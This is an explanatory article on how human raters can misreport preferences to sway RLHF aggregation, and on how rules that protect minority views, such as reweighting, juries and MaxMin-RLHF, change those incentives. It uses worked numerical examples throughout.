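# Strategic misreporting when preference learning protects minority views

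## How raters' judgements are combined, and what a misreport is

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. In its most common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train the system to give more answers like the ones people picked. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) described RLHF as the main method companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google used to make their language models more capable and easier to control.

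Raters are the people who make these judgements (papers also call them "labelers", "annotators" or "evaluators"). They disagree about politics, humour and how cautious medical advice should be, and standard training merges their answers into a single result. A minority, meaning raters whose preferences differ from those of most of the panel, can end up with little influence over that result. Several research groups have proposed methods that give a minority more say. But any method that responds to what raters report may also let a rater who understands the method gain by misreporting, which means stating something other than their true preference in order to change the outcome.

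### From pairwise choices to a trained system

Training usually runs in two stages. Developers begin by fitting a reward model, a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a score, r, for the answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links these scores to raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) writes the penalty for each recorded choice as log(1 + e^−d), where d is the lead of the chosen answer over the rejected one. The penalty is 0.31 if the reward model puts the chosen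 answer 1 point ahead and 1.31 if it puts that answer 1 point behind.

Developers then train the policy, the system's way of choosing outputs, to earn high scores from the reward model. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original system, so that training does not damage its other abilities. In the ideal case, the trained policy's probability of giving each answer is the original probability multiplied by e^(β·r), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%. Here r is the answer's score, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

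Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A, 40 prefer answer B, and the original system gives each answer half the time. The best-fitting lead for A is log(60/40), or about 0.41 points. The trained system gives A 60% of the time with β at 1, 88% with β at 5, and 98% with β at 10. With β at 10, the 40 raters who prefer B see it in only about 2% of replies, even though every vote counted equally in the fitting.

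### Why disagreement forces a choice of rule

If raters shared one view and differed only by mistake, the fitted scores would estimate that view, and more data would improve the estimate. When raters really disagree, there is no shared view to estimate. Halpern and colleagues argue that fitting one set of scores then becomes an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many raters' reports into one result.

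Given unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, a reward model fitted with Bradley–Terry ranks answers by how often each would beat a randomly drawn rival. This is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. It favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others reject. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting. This changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win.

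The choice of rule can decide the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Borda gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to the next choice on each ballot, and A wins. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time and, if the majorities form a cycle, discards the narrowest one, which makes B the winner. The ballots don't determine which rule is correct, so a developer who fits a reward model has picked one, knowingly or not.

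### Four meanings of protecting a minority

Suppose five raters are deciding how cautious a chatbot should be with medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 10. Three want 8 and two want 2. If all five report truthfully and the developer takes the average, the setting is 5.6. Protecting the two raters who want 2 could mean any of four things, which lead to quite different settings.

Protecting a minority view could mean giving the group that holds it a proportional share, which is influence over the outcome that matches the group's share of the panel. A policy that behaves at level 8 in 60% of conversations and at level 2 in the other 40% gives the two raters exactly that. A system that shows the user several answers and reserves some of the places for the minority's choice does roughly the same.

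Protecting minority views could also mean giving weight to strong preferences. Suppose each rater loses one unit of utility for every point between the setting and their wish. Summed welfare, the total of all raters' utilities, is then highest at 8, and the minority gets nothing. If the two minority raters lose three units per point while the others still lose one, the best setting is 2. This kind of protection depends on how much people care, so a minority with mild preferences is not entitled to it. It also needs information that pairwise choices mostly lack. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between two strongly opposed camps. The developer has to ask raters for more information, which they can exaggerate.

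A welfare floor instead guarantees that no rater or group falls below a set level of utility. If nobody may end up more than 4 points from the setting they want, the developer can choose any setting from 4 to 6. A max-min rule, which makes the worst-off rater as well off as possible, picks 5. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat max-min as a special case of a limit on the harm that a system may do to any individual. The max-min result does not depend on how many raters hold each view, so it is still 5 with ninety-nine raters at 8 and one at 2.

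A developer could also give chosen raters extra weight, though someone must then decide which raters qualify. Counting each minority rater's report twice lowers the average from 5.6 to about 4.6. This breaks anonymity, the democratic voting norm that the result should not change if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether that norm should bind AI developers, who may have reason to trust some raters more, for example because of their experience.

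### Kinds of misreport

The plain average is 5.6. If one of the two raters who want 2 reports 0 instead, the average falls to 5.2, which is nearer to what that rater wants. This is called exaggeration, which means overstating the direction or strength of a true preference. The rater needs to know very little to do this and only has to guess that the others will pull the average upwards. Conitzer and colleagues call it a natural strategy wherever raters score answers on such a scale, and point out that taking the median instead of the average removes the incentive.

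Raters can't state how strong their preference is in a pairwise choice, but they can also exaggerate it there, by picking their favourite more consistently than their real preference would lead them to. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater for whom A is 1 point better than B picks A in 73% of comparisons between the two. If the rater picks A in 95% of them, they look like someone for whom A is 3 points better. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines misreporting this way, as answering every comparison as if the rater held some other set of scores.

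Rules that help whoever is worst off encourage a different lie, which is to understate one's satisfaction. A rater who would be quite happy with a setting of 5 claims to find it intolerable, and the rule moves the setting towards the one they prefer.

Raters can also rank a strong rival falsely low. In the 23-voter example, nine voters want B, which loses to C by one Borda point. If two of the nine move C from second place to last, C drops to 23 points, A rises to 22, and B wins with 24. B also wins if three do this. If five or more do, A gains enough points to win, which is the outcome all nine like least. This misreport therefore requires fairly exact knowledge of the other ballots or some coordination, while exaggerating on a scale requires very little of either.

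Another misreport is to hide support for an answer that is sure to win. Suppose a system shows three answers, and the rule reduces a rater's voting weight each time an answer they supported is chosen. A rater who likes a popular answer can leave it unmarked, rely on others to get it chosen, and save their weight for an answer that needs more support.

Claiming a false group membership pays when a rule treats groups differently. Take the version of the panel in which minority reports count twice and the average is 4.6. If one of the three raters who want 8 passes as a member of the favoured group, that rater's 8 also counts twice and the average rises to 5.0. Here a majority rater profits from a protection meant for the minority. (Opening several accounts in order to vote more than once is a separate problem.)

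Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that voters may have less incentive to manipulate when they lack full information about the other votes or the voting rule, but they warn developers against relying on this ignorance. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, say that raters become strategic agents once they understand how the developer combines their answers.

### Strategyproof rules and their limits

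A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A rater can therefore report truthfully without guessing what the others will do.

Wojtowicz and colleagues give an equivalent description that makes failures easy to spot. A strategyproof rule in effect offers each rater a menu of outcomes, fixed entirely by the other raters' reports, and delivers the one that rater likes best. Averaging fails this test. If the other four reports are 8, 8, 8 and 2, the remaining minority rater can move the average anywhere from 5.2 (by reporting 0) to 7.2 (by reporting 10). A rater who wants 2 would like 5.2 best, but an honest report delivers 5.6.

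Full strategyproofness is demanding, so researchers also use a weaker standard. A rule is approximately strategyproof, or ε-strategyproof, if no rater can gain more than a small amount ε by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues average this gain over the randomness in the rater's answers. For a plain average of five raters' reports, ε is 1.6 points on the scale. In the worst case, four raters ask for 10 and the fifth, who wants 8, reports 0, which lowers the average from 9.6 to 8. With a hundred raters, the largest possible gain is about 0.1. Large panels therefore limit what any one person can gain by exaggerating, but not what a group acting together can gain.

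An and Du describe a related measure, regret, which is the most a participant could have gained from any misreport, given what the others reported. Computer scientists who design auctions with neural networks estimate regret by searching for the most profitable misreport. If the search misses it, they underestimate regret, and the auction looks safer than it is.

There is a well-known limit on what a strategyproof rule can achieve. Allan Gibbard, a philosopher, and Mark Satterthwaite, an economist, proved it independently in the 1970s. Their theorem covers rules that meet three conditions:

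- There are at least three outcomes, each of which wins under some set of reports.
- Raters may hold any ranking of the outcomes.
- The rule picks one outcome without using chance.

Any strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's first choice always wins. Shah's university lecture slides, *CSC304 L15*, mention that always choosing the same winner, regardless of the ballots, also never rewards a lie. The theorem doesn't cover this rule because the other outcomes can never win.

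When there are only two outcomes and the majority decides, a rater can't gain by misreporting, because a vote against their favourite can only hurt its chances. This doesn't carry over to pairwise comparison, even though each question offers only two answers. The reward model also uses each choice to score many other answers, so a rater who cares about the final system is voting on all of them at once.

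There is more room to relax the other two conditions. On a single scale like the panel's, many rankings cannot occur (a rater who wants 2 will prefer 4 to 6, and 6 to 8), which is why the median works. Kleine Buening and colleagues' Pessimistic Median of MLEs extends the idea to many scales at once and is approximately strategyproof. Another option is a random dictatorship, which draws one rater by lot and follows that rater's preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove it strategyproof. A rater who isn't drawn has no effect on the result, and the rater who is drawn gets what they reported, so neither can gain by lying. On the panel, it yields 8 with a probability of 60% and 2 with a probability of 40%. Payments and limited vote budgets, which the theorem leaves out, make raters give up money or votes for a stronger report. Giving chosen raters extra weight does not, on its own, relax any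 of the conditions.

### Strategic, careless and hostile raters

All of this concerns strategic raters, who have real preferences about how the system behaves and lie only when lying serves them, so changing their incentives changes what they report.

A careless rater has no such aim. Suppose 90% of attentive raters prefer A to B, and a fifth of all answers are random clicks. The recorded share for A falls to 82%, and its fitted lead shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.5. A still comes out ahead, and the usual remedies are more answers per question and attention checks. Making the rule strategyproof would not help, because a careless rater does not respond to the rule.

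A saboteur wants the system to behave badly, or wants to corrupt the data for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues separate their work from research on this threat. That research assumes that an attacker has altered some fraction of the data, and it takes its defences from robust statistics. A strategyproof rule is little help against a saboteur, who has no reason to lie under it and can report a sincere preference for harmful answers. A cap on how far any one rater can move the result limits the damage, but some of the methods that protect minorities raise that cap.

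## Giving minority or dissenting raters extra weight

Developers can give raters extra weight based on the group they declare, the group inferred from their answers, or how far their answers are from the majority's, regardless of group. A rater who wants the extra weight has to lie about something different in each case.

### Weight by declared group

Survey statisticians routinely reweight samples that underrepresent a group. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the same correction to the people who label training data. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the rater pool. In their example, the population splits evenly between types A and B, but two-thirds of the pool is type A, so type A gets a weight of 0.75 and type B gets 1.5. Since type B's weight is twice type A's, the developer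 can include every type B label twice and train as usual.

In a test on simulated labels for 3,000 tweets, the corrected model estimated what share of people would find a tweet offensive about as well as a model trained on a balanced pool. Its yes-or-no accuracy hardly changed. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, the correction did not help on the full set of tweets.

On the five-rater panel from the previous section, three raters want a caution setting of 8 and two want 2. If the public is evenly divided, this correction makes each minority report count 1.5 times as much as a majority report. The average falls from 5.6 to 5.0, halfway between the two groups' preferred settings.

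That result depends on what raters declare about themselves. If one of the three majority raters falsely claims to belong to the minority, that rater's 8 also counts 1.5 times and the average rises to 5.23. If all three do so, the weights cancel out and the average returns to 5.6. A single majority rater who claims membership and also reports 10 instead of 8 moves it to 5.69, which more than undoes the protection. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that annotators sometimes give inaccurate information about themselves. (A later section covers the evidence on how often hired raters do this.)

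Quotas create a similar incentive. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes drawing a panel by lot, with minimum and maximum numbers of members from each demographic category. Raters with the same relevant traits have the same chance of selection, and the lottery keeps people in scarce categories from having almost no chance. Suppose 100 people in a pool of 1,000 belong to a scarce category, and a panel of 100 must include 50 of them. Each person in the category has a 50% chance of a seat, compared with 5.6% for everyone else, so falsely claiming to belong to it makes selection about nine times as likely.

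A developer can also deliberately give groups more or less weight than their share of the population. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that predicts how each person who labelled a dataset would judge a new online comment. The developer sets the makeup of a jury, typically of twelve, using traits the labellers declared, such as gender, race and political affiliation. The program draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each jury, and takes the median of those averages. The makeup can change with the subject, so that a comment about women's issues goes to a jury with more women.

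In one study, researchers asked moderators of online communities to compose juries for a hypothetical platform. In the sixteen juries that could be analysed, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times. These juries changed about 14% of the decisions on whether a comment was toxic. Decisions changed more often for comments on which the original annotators had disagreed.

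Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, extends the idea to choosing a chatbot's answers. A small reward model stands in for each juror, ranking candidate answers and voting on them. In a demonstration with simulated people from three centuries, each period received the same number of jurors. Freedman lists resistance to strategic voting among the properties a developer has to trade off when choosing the voting rule. Earlier work that Freedman cites found that ten comparisons were enough to fit a new person's model, so ten false answers could shape how a juror votes on every later question.

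Declared traits are also only a rough guide to views. Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. Men rated the same kinds of answers 18% less toxic than women did, but people within each group disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity within the groups they compared ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Giving women's ratings extra weight would therefore also give it to many women who judge toxicity as the average man does.

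### Weight by a group inferred from answers

A developer can sort raters by how they answer instead of relying on declarations. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes earlier methods that cluster raters by preference pattern and fit a separate reward model to each cluster. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) gives each cluster a written description of its members' values and assigns a new rater to the cluster that best predicts that rater's past answers. On two datasets, two clusters kept 60% and 51% of the usable information about individual raters. In one of the datasets, which consisted of opinion questions, nearly everyone in one cluster described themselves as conservative. The method uses clusters to predict ratings, but a developer could also assign weights to them.

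Suppose the developer splits the five-rater panel into the two tightest clusters and gives the smaller one a weight of 1.5. With truthful reports, the average is again 5.0. Claiming a false identity no longer helps, but a majority rater can raise the average by reporting 4.9 instead of 8. The program then groups that rater with the two who want 2, so the two raters still reporting 8 become the smaller cluster and receive the extra weight, and the average rises to 5.48. Reporting 10 would raise it only to 5.33, so this rater gains more by moving towards the other side than by exaggerating.

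The trick works only if the split is nearly even and the rater knows precisely where the boundary lies, and on a large panel one person's answer could rarely be decisive. It is easier with many questions. A majority rater can answer as the minority would on questions they care little about, join the minority cluster, and get its extra weight on the questions that matter to them. The drawback for the rater is that their false answers count too, unless the developer sorts raters with a separate questionnaire and then discards it.

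### Weight by distance from the majority

Choices can also be weighted by how far they depart from the majority view, without sorting raters into groups. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this while training reward models for seven countries. An existing reward model, trained on broad data, stood in for the majority. When a rater chose an answer that this "global" model scored lower than the rejected one, the weight of the choice rose with the gap between the scores. A 1-point gap multiplied the weight by 2.7 and a 3-point gap by 20.

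They included this scheme as a comparison and do not recommend it. It predicted 56.6% of held-out choices correctly, against 62.1% for ordinary training. With a larger starting model the figures were 61.8% and 62.9%. Their own method does the opposite and shrinks the weight of large disagreements, so that at its default setting a 3-point gap leaves a weight of only 0.05. Used alone, this scored 61.1% and 63.0%, which is not clearly better than ordinary training. (It did somewhat better with the smaller model when they also removed choices that agreed with the global model.)

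Overall accuracy doesn't show how well a model predicts the views that set a country apart. On the pairs where raters disagreed with the global model, boosting dissent raised the smaller model's accuracy from 27.4% to 46.7%, while damping dissent lowered it to 18.2%. Oh and colleagues warn that a high score on these pairs may indicate a biased model, because the further a choice departs from a strong consensus, the more likely it is to be a mistake. But raters with unusual values also depart from the consensus, so damping dissent reduces the influence of the people a protective rule is meant to help.

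Suppose each report on the panel gets a weight of 1 plus a tenth of its distance from the median of 8. The majority reports keep a weight of 1 and the minority reports get 1.6, for an average of 4.90. If one minority rater reports 0, that report's weight rises to 1.8 and the average falls to 4.25. The rater lowers the average by 0.65 points, compared with 0.40 under equal weights. A majority rater can also benefit from exaggerating, since reporting 10 increases that report's weight and raises the average to 5.38.

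### Weights fixed in advance and weights computed from reports

The table adds a rule that penalises distance, with a weight of 1 minus a tenth of the distance from the median.

| Weighting rule | All reports truthful | One minority rater reports 0 | One majority rater reports 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.60 | 5.20 | 6.00 |
| 1.5 for the declared minority | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.33 |
| Bonus for distance | 4.90 | 4.25 | 5.38 |
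| Penalty for distance | 6.74 | 6.89 | 7.11 |

When the developer fixes weights before reports arrive, a rater can't change their own weight by answering differently, but the weights still affect how much each rater gains by exaggerating. Each minority rater on the panel holds 25% of the total weight instead of 20%, so lowering a report by 2 points moves the average by 0.50 instead of 0.40. Each majority rater's share falls to about 17%, so a 2-point exaggeration moves the average by only 0.33.

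Under the distance bonus, both sides gain more from exaggerating than they did with equal weights. A minority rater who reports 0 pulls the average down both because the number is lower and because it gets more weight. The lower number alone would account for 0.52 of the 0.65-point gain, and the extra weight adds the other 0.13.

Penalising distance discourages the minority from exaggerating, since reporting 0 moves the setting away from what these raters want. But it does so by taking away most of their influence. Even when everyone is truthful, the setting is 6.74, which is worse for the minority than the plain average. A majority rater still gains by reporting 10, because a distance of 2 reduces that rater's weight only slightly.

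Fixed weights can also work with a strategyproof rule. In a random dictatorship, the developer can give each minority rater 1.5 times a majority rater's chance of being drawn. The panel then gets 8 half the time and 2 half the time, and no rater gains by misstating a preference. Raters still have an incentive to lie about which group they belong to. Checking membership costs money and requires sensitive personal data, and some traits, such as political outlook, can't be proven with a document.

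### How much influence each rater gets

Giving a small group extra weight also gives each of its members extra weight. In an equally weighted panel of 2,000, each rater has 0.05% of the total. If a group of 20 holds half the weight, each member has 2.5%, fifty times as much. On a scale from 0 to 10, one equally weighted rater can move the average by at most 0.005 points. One of the 20 can move it by up to 0.25 points, and all 20 together can move it by up to 5.

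This makes the panel easier to corrupt. An outsider who wants a quarter of the influence would have to win over 500 equally weighted raters, but only ten members of the favoured group. It also makes the results less reliable even when everyone answers honestly, because 20 people hold half the weight and their individual quirks affect the average more. By the usual survey formula, an average with these weights is about as noisy as one from 79 equally weighted people.

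The jury experiment shows that such ratios are plausible. When moderators gave non-binary jurors 31.5 times their share of the dataset, the average non-binary annotator's influence rose by the same factor, because the system was drawing on the same people. Gordon and colleagues limit the danger in two ways, though neither would stop a coordinated group. They take the median across many juries, which dampens the effect of a juror who sits on only a few, and their interface excludes groups with too few members to fill the repeated draws.

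Recruiting more people from the group spreads the influence out. If the group has 200 members instead of 20, half the total weight gives each member 0.25%. Capping individual weight is cheaper but weakens the protection. If nobody may hold more than 0.5%, the group of 20 can hold at most 10% of the total.

### Manipulation through who is counted

Baum (2024) argues in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that considering only manipulation by raters is too narrow. He counts as manipulation any action that changes society's combined values so that the result suits the person acting. Besides misreporting, people can manipulate who counts as a member of society and how members' values are measured and combined. A system's designers are especially well placed to do this because they can choose, from several ethically respectable rules, the one that delivers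 the result they already wanted.

The panel supports his claim. A developer who wants a setting of 5 can get an average of 5.0 by giving the minority a weight of 1.5, recruiting one more rater who wants 2, or dropping one who wants 8. None of these steps requires a rater to lie. A strategyproof rule does not prevent this, because it takes the panel and the weights as given.

Baum also argues that some manipulation is good. His example is the campaign for women's suffrage, which changed election results by extending the vote to people who should have had it. He suggests judging a manipulation by whether an existing collective process supports it, whether it improves whose views are counted or how they are measured or combined, and whether it is right on independent ethical grounds. The system's designer has to supply this standard, because society's combined values are not known until someone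 has decided whose views to count.

The claim is easy to accept because his definition is broad enough to cover honest persuasion and open campaigns for reform, which few people would ordinarily call manipulation. A lie that improves the result is a harder case. Suppose the public is evenly divided, so that 5.0 would be the representative setting, but the developer uses equal weights and gets 5.6. If a minority rater falsely reports 0, the average falls to 5.2, so the lie is an improvement if judged by the outcome alone.

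Misreporting stops being a correction when other raters respond in kind. If all five raters go to their preferred extreme, the average is 6.0, which is further from 5.0 than the honest result. The suffrage campaign did not have this weakness, because it openly asked for a change in the rule and did not depend on others staying honest. Baum's argument therefore supports changing unfair weights, but it gives much less support to raters who privately correct them by lying.

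Even weights that are fixed in the formula depend on the reports if developers see the reports before setting them. Committing to the weights beforehand prevents this. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish the composition of their juries so that the people affected can object. Raters could also use this information to work out which group to claim, so developers would do better to record raters' declared groups before announcing the weights. This works less well with raters who return for a second round, since they will have seen the first round's weights.

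### The case for extra weight

Equal weights favour the majority when the pool is lopsided. In the jury experiment's dataset, 74% of annotators were White. A standard model trained on their combined labels missed individual Black annotators' ratings by an average of 1.12 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.83 for Asian annotators. Predicting each annotator's ratings separately cut these errors to 0.65 and 0.62, without giving anyone extra weight. Moderators who favoured particular groups often explained that their members had relevant experience or that the comments targeted them. These reasons concern knowledge as well as fairness, and equal weights don't reflect them.

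Other evidence is stronger for keeping dissenting ratings in the data than for giving them extra weight. Ali and colleagues found that training on all ratings reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than training on majority votes. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Malaysian raters which of three answers to each question were acceptable. For 79% of 107 questions, at least two of the three raters accepted more than one answer, but picking a single winner would keep only one.

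That figure is weaker evidence about minorities than it seems. Raters accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if those acceptances had fallen at random, about 80% of questions would have shown the same pattern. The result is a good reason to keep several acceptable answers, but it does not show that a distinct group was losing out. Chua and colleagues also caution that an answer is not always valid just because few people chose it.

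The strongest argument for fixed weights is that false claims of membership can do only limited damage. If majority raters lie about their group but report their preferences honestly, they can at most return the panel's average to 5.6, the result under equal weights. On a panel of 2,000 with the same split, one false claim moves the average by less than 0.001 points, and half the majority must lie to move it from 5.0 to 5.33. This limit fails when the same raters also exaggerate, as in the 5.69 result, so a developer who uses fixed weights has reason to avoid combining them with a plain average. A bonus for distance has no comparable defence, because it gives raters on both sides a reason to exaggerate even if nobody lies about their group.

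## Training for the worst-off group

A developer who weights raters by group or by distance from the majority decides beforehand what earns extra weight. The developer can instead adjust the weights during training, by checking how well the system serves each group and training it for whichever group it serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this max-min rule to language models, drawing on the egalitarian rule in social choice theory.

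Training for the worst-off group was proposed to address a weakness of ordinary training. A single reward model fitted to pooled choices learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. The resulting system provably serves a group worse than a system trained for that group alone, by at least an amount proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the data and ε measures how far its preferences differ from everyone else's. For a given ε, this minimum shortfall is 1.8 times as large for a group with 10% of the data as for a group with 50%.

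### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The method first sorts raters into groups without asking them who they are. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The program assigns each rater to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable, then refits each model to the choices of the raters assigned to it. It repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

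Training the policy comes next. At each step, the program works out the average score that the current policy earns from each group's reward model, finds the group with the lowest average, and adjusts the policy to raise that group's score. Once another group falls to last place, the adjustments switch to that group. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

(lowest average score of any group) − λ × (drift from the original system)

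where λ sets the size of the usual penalty for drifting. A group's size does not appear in this formula, so even three raters get full protection if the developer allows enough groups for them to form their own.

Comparing groups in this way requires an assumption that can't be inferred from raters' choices. Adding 2 points to every score in one group's reward model doesn't change how well the model fits those choices, but it could lift that group out of last place. The developer therefore has to set a common zero, for example by setting the original system's average score to 0 for every group, and a different zero can change which group counts as worst off.

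### What the original experiments found

The first test used film reviews and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated a majority that preferred positive reviews and supplied 80% of the data, and a minority that preferred short reviews. Ordinary training produced positive but long-winded text, while max-min training produced text that was both positive and short. Those two preferences are compatible, so the test provides little evidence about groups that want opposite things.

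A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model predicted 72% of the first group's choices but only 42% of the second's, which is worse than random guessing. The sorting step put every simulated rater in the correct group after four rounds.

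Chakraborty and colleagues then trained full systems for three pairs of groups and asked GPT-4 how often each group would prefer the result to the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives these win rates as percentages, with group B as the minority in the last column.

| Pair of groups | Max-min (A / B) | Ordinary training, equal groups (A / B) | Ordinary training, 10 to 1 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
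| 2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| 3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Group B's win rate was 10 to 15 points higher under max-min training than under ordinary training with B as a small minority, and group A's did not fall. But the max-min reward models were trained on raters split evenly between the groups, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary training on equal groups, where group B gained only 8, 2 and 3 points. Each win rate is based on 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points. The results are reasonable evidence that lopsided data hurts minorities, and weaker evidence that max-min training does better than balancing the data. The simulated raters had no reason to lie, so the results don't show how max-min training handles strategic misreporting.

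### Moving weight towards the largest loss

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea without fitting separate reward models. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on raters' choices. The loss is the penalty for predicting a choice badly. The method aims to make the largest group loss as small as possible, so the developer must know which group each choice came from.

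The program keeps a weight for every group. At each step, it draws a choice from the data and multiplies the weight of the group that made it by an amount that grows with the loss on that choice. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100% and adjusts the policy, by more when that group's weight is higher. A correction for group size stops large groups from gaining weight because the program draws them more often. Suppose two groups start with 50% each, their losses stay at 0.9 and 0.5, and the step size is 0.01. The group with the larger loss has about 60% of the weight after 100 steps and 88% after 500. In practice, that group's loss should fall as the policy adapts, which slows the shift.

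In tests on opinion data from many countries, Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-served groups and smaller gaps between groups. They concede that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between the worst-case and ordinary objectives.

A group can have a large loss without being badly served. A group that picks between two answers at random has a loss of at least 0.69 whatever the system does, while a group that picks the same answer 95% of the time can have a loss as low as 0.20. The worst-group objective can therefore give weight to careless or indifferent raters who aren't being harmed. Suppose 90% of one group's choices and 60% of another's favour the same answer, and the system cannot treat the groups differently. The worst-group objective fits a preference of 60%, compared with 75% for ordinary training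 on equal amounts of data from each group. The group with the weaker preference determines the result, so if its members want the system to give that answer as often as possible, they gain by exaggerating their support for it.

If the groups favour opposite answers, the fitted preference is 50% however extreme their reports are, so exaggerating gains nothing on a single pair. Ramesh and colleagues reduce such conflicts by adding the group's name to the prompt, so the system can answer different groups differently. This doesn't help when one setting has to serve everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that both this method and MaxMin-RLHF assume truthful feedback.

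### Understating the value of a compromise

To see how much a rater can gain by looking worse off under a max-min rule, suppose raters A and B are judging three answers: A's favourite, B's favourite and a compromise. Each rater values their own favourite at 1, the other's at 0 and the compromise at 0.6. The rule can pick an answer at random, with probabilities chosen to make the lower of the two raters' average values as high as possible. If both raters are truthful, the rule always picks the compromise, and each gets 0.6.

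Now suppose B reports that the compromise is worth only 0.5. If the rule still gave the compromise every time, B would appear worse off than A, so the rule gives B's favourite some of the time. If the rule gives the compromise with probability p, A's average is 0.6p and B's reported average is 0.5p + (1 − p). These are equal when p is 10/11. B's true average is then 0.636, and A's has dropped to 0.545.

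The gain grows as B understates further, until the compromise looks so poor that tossing a coin between the two favourites seems better.

| A's report for the compromise | B's report for the compromise | What the rule does | A truly gets | B truly gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Always gives the compromise | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Compromise 91%, B's favourite 9% | 0.545 | 0.636 |
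| 0.6 | 0.41 | Compromise 84%, B's favourite 16% | 0.504 | 0.664 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Each favourite 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Each favourite 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |

To gain the most from lying, B has to know roughly how A values the compromise, because reporting a value below 0.4 leaves B worse off than honesty would. A modest understatement is safer. In the last row, both raters understate too much, so the rule drops an answer they both prefer to a coin toss and both end up worse off.

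Putting all raters on a common scale does not prevent this misreporting, since both raters' values already run from 0 to 1. The misreport is also hard to detect. If one unit of value equals one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, an honest B picks their own favourite over the compromise in 60% of comparisons, and the compromise over A's favourite in 65%. To report a value of 0.5 for the compromise, B changes both figures to 62%, and a few dozen comparisons would not be enough to distinguish that change from chance.

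Grouping raters reduces what one person can gain by misreporting. Suppose B is one of 30 like-minded raters, and their group's reward model reflects the average of their reports. If only B reports 0.5, B gains about 0.001, compared with 0.036 if all 30 do so. A max-min rule over individuals does not dilute one person's report in this way. If 99 raters are at 8 on the caution scale and one is at 2, that one rater can move the setting from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. Under a plain average, the same lie would move the result by 0.02.

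### The proof that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the point with a two-rater example. Each answer has two features, which could be detail and warmth. A balanced answer has half a unit of each, and a detailed answer has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. Rater 1 values only detail, at 1 per unit, while Rater 2 values each feature at 0.5 per unit.

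| | Balanced answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2's true value | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Rater 1's value after misreporting | 0 | 0.75 |

With truthful reports, the lowest value is 0.5 for the balanced answer and 0.375 for the detailed one, so the rule picks the balanced answer. If rater 1 instead claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, their reported value for the balanced answer falls to 0 and their value for the detailed answer stays the same. The lowest reported value is now 0 for the balanced answer and 0.375 for the detailed one, so the rule picks the detailed answer, and rater 1's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

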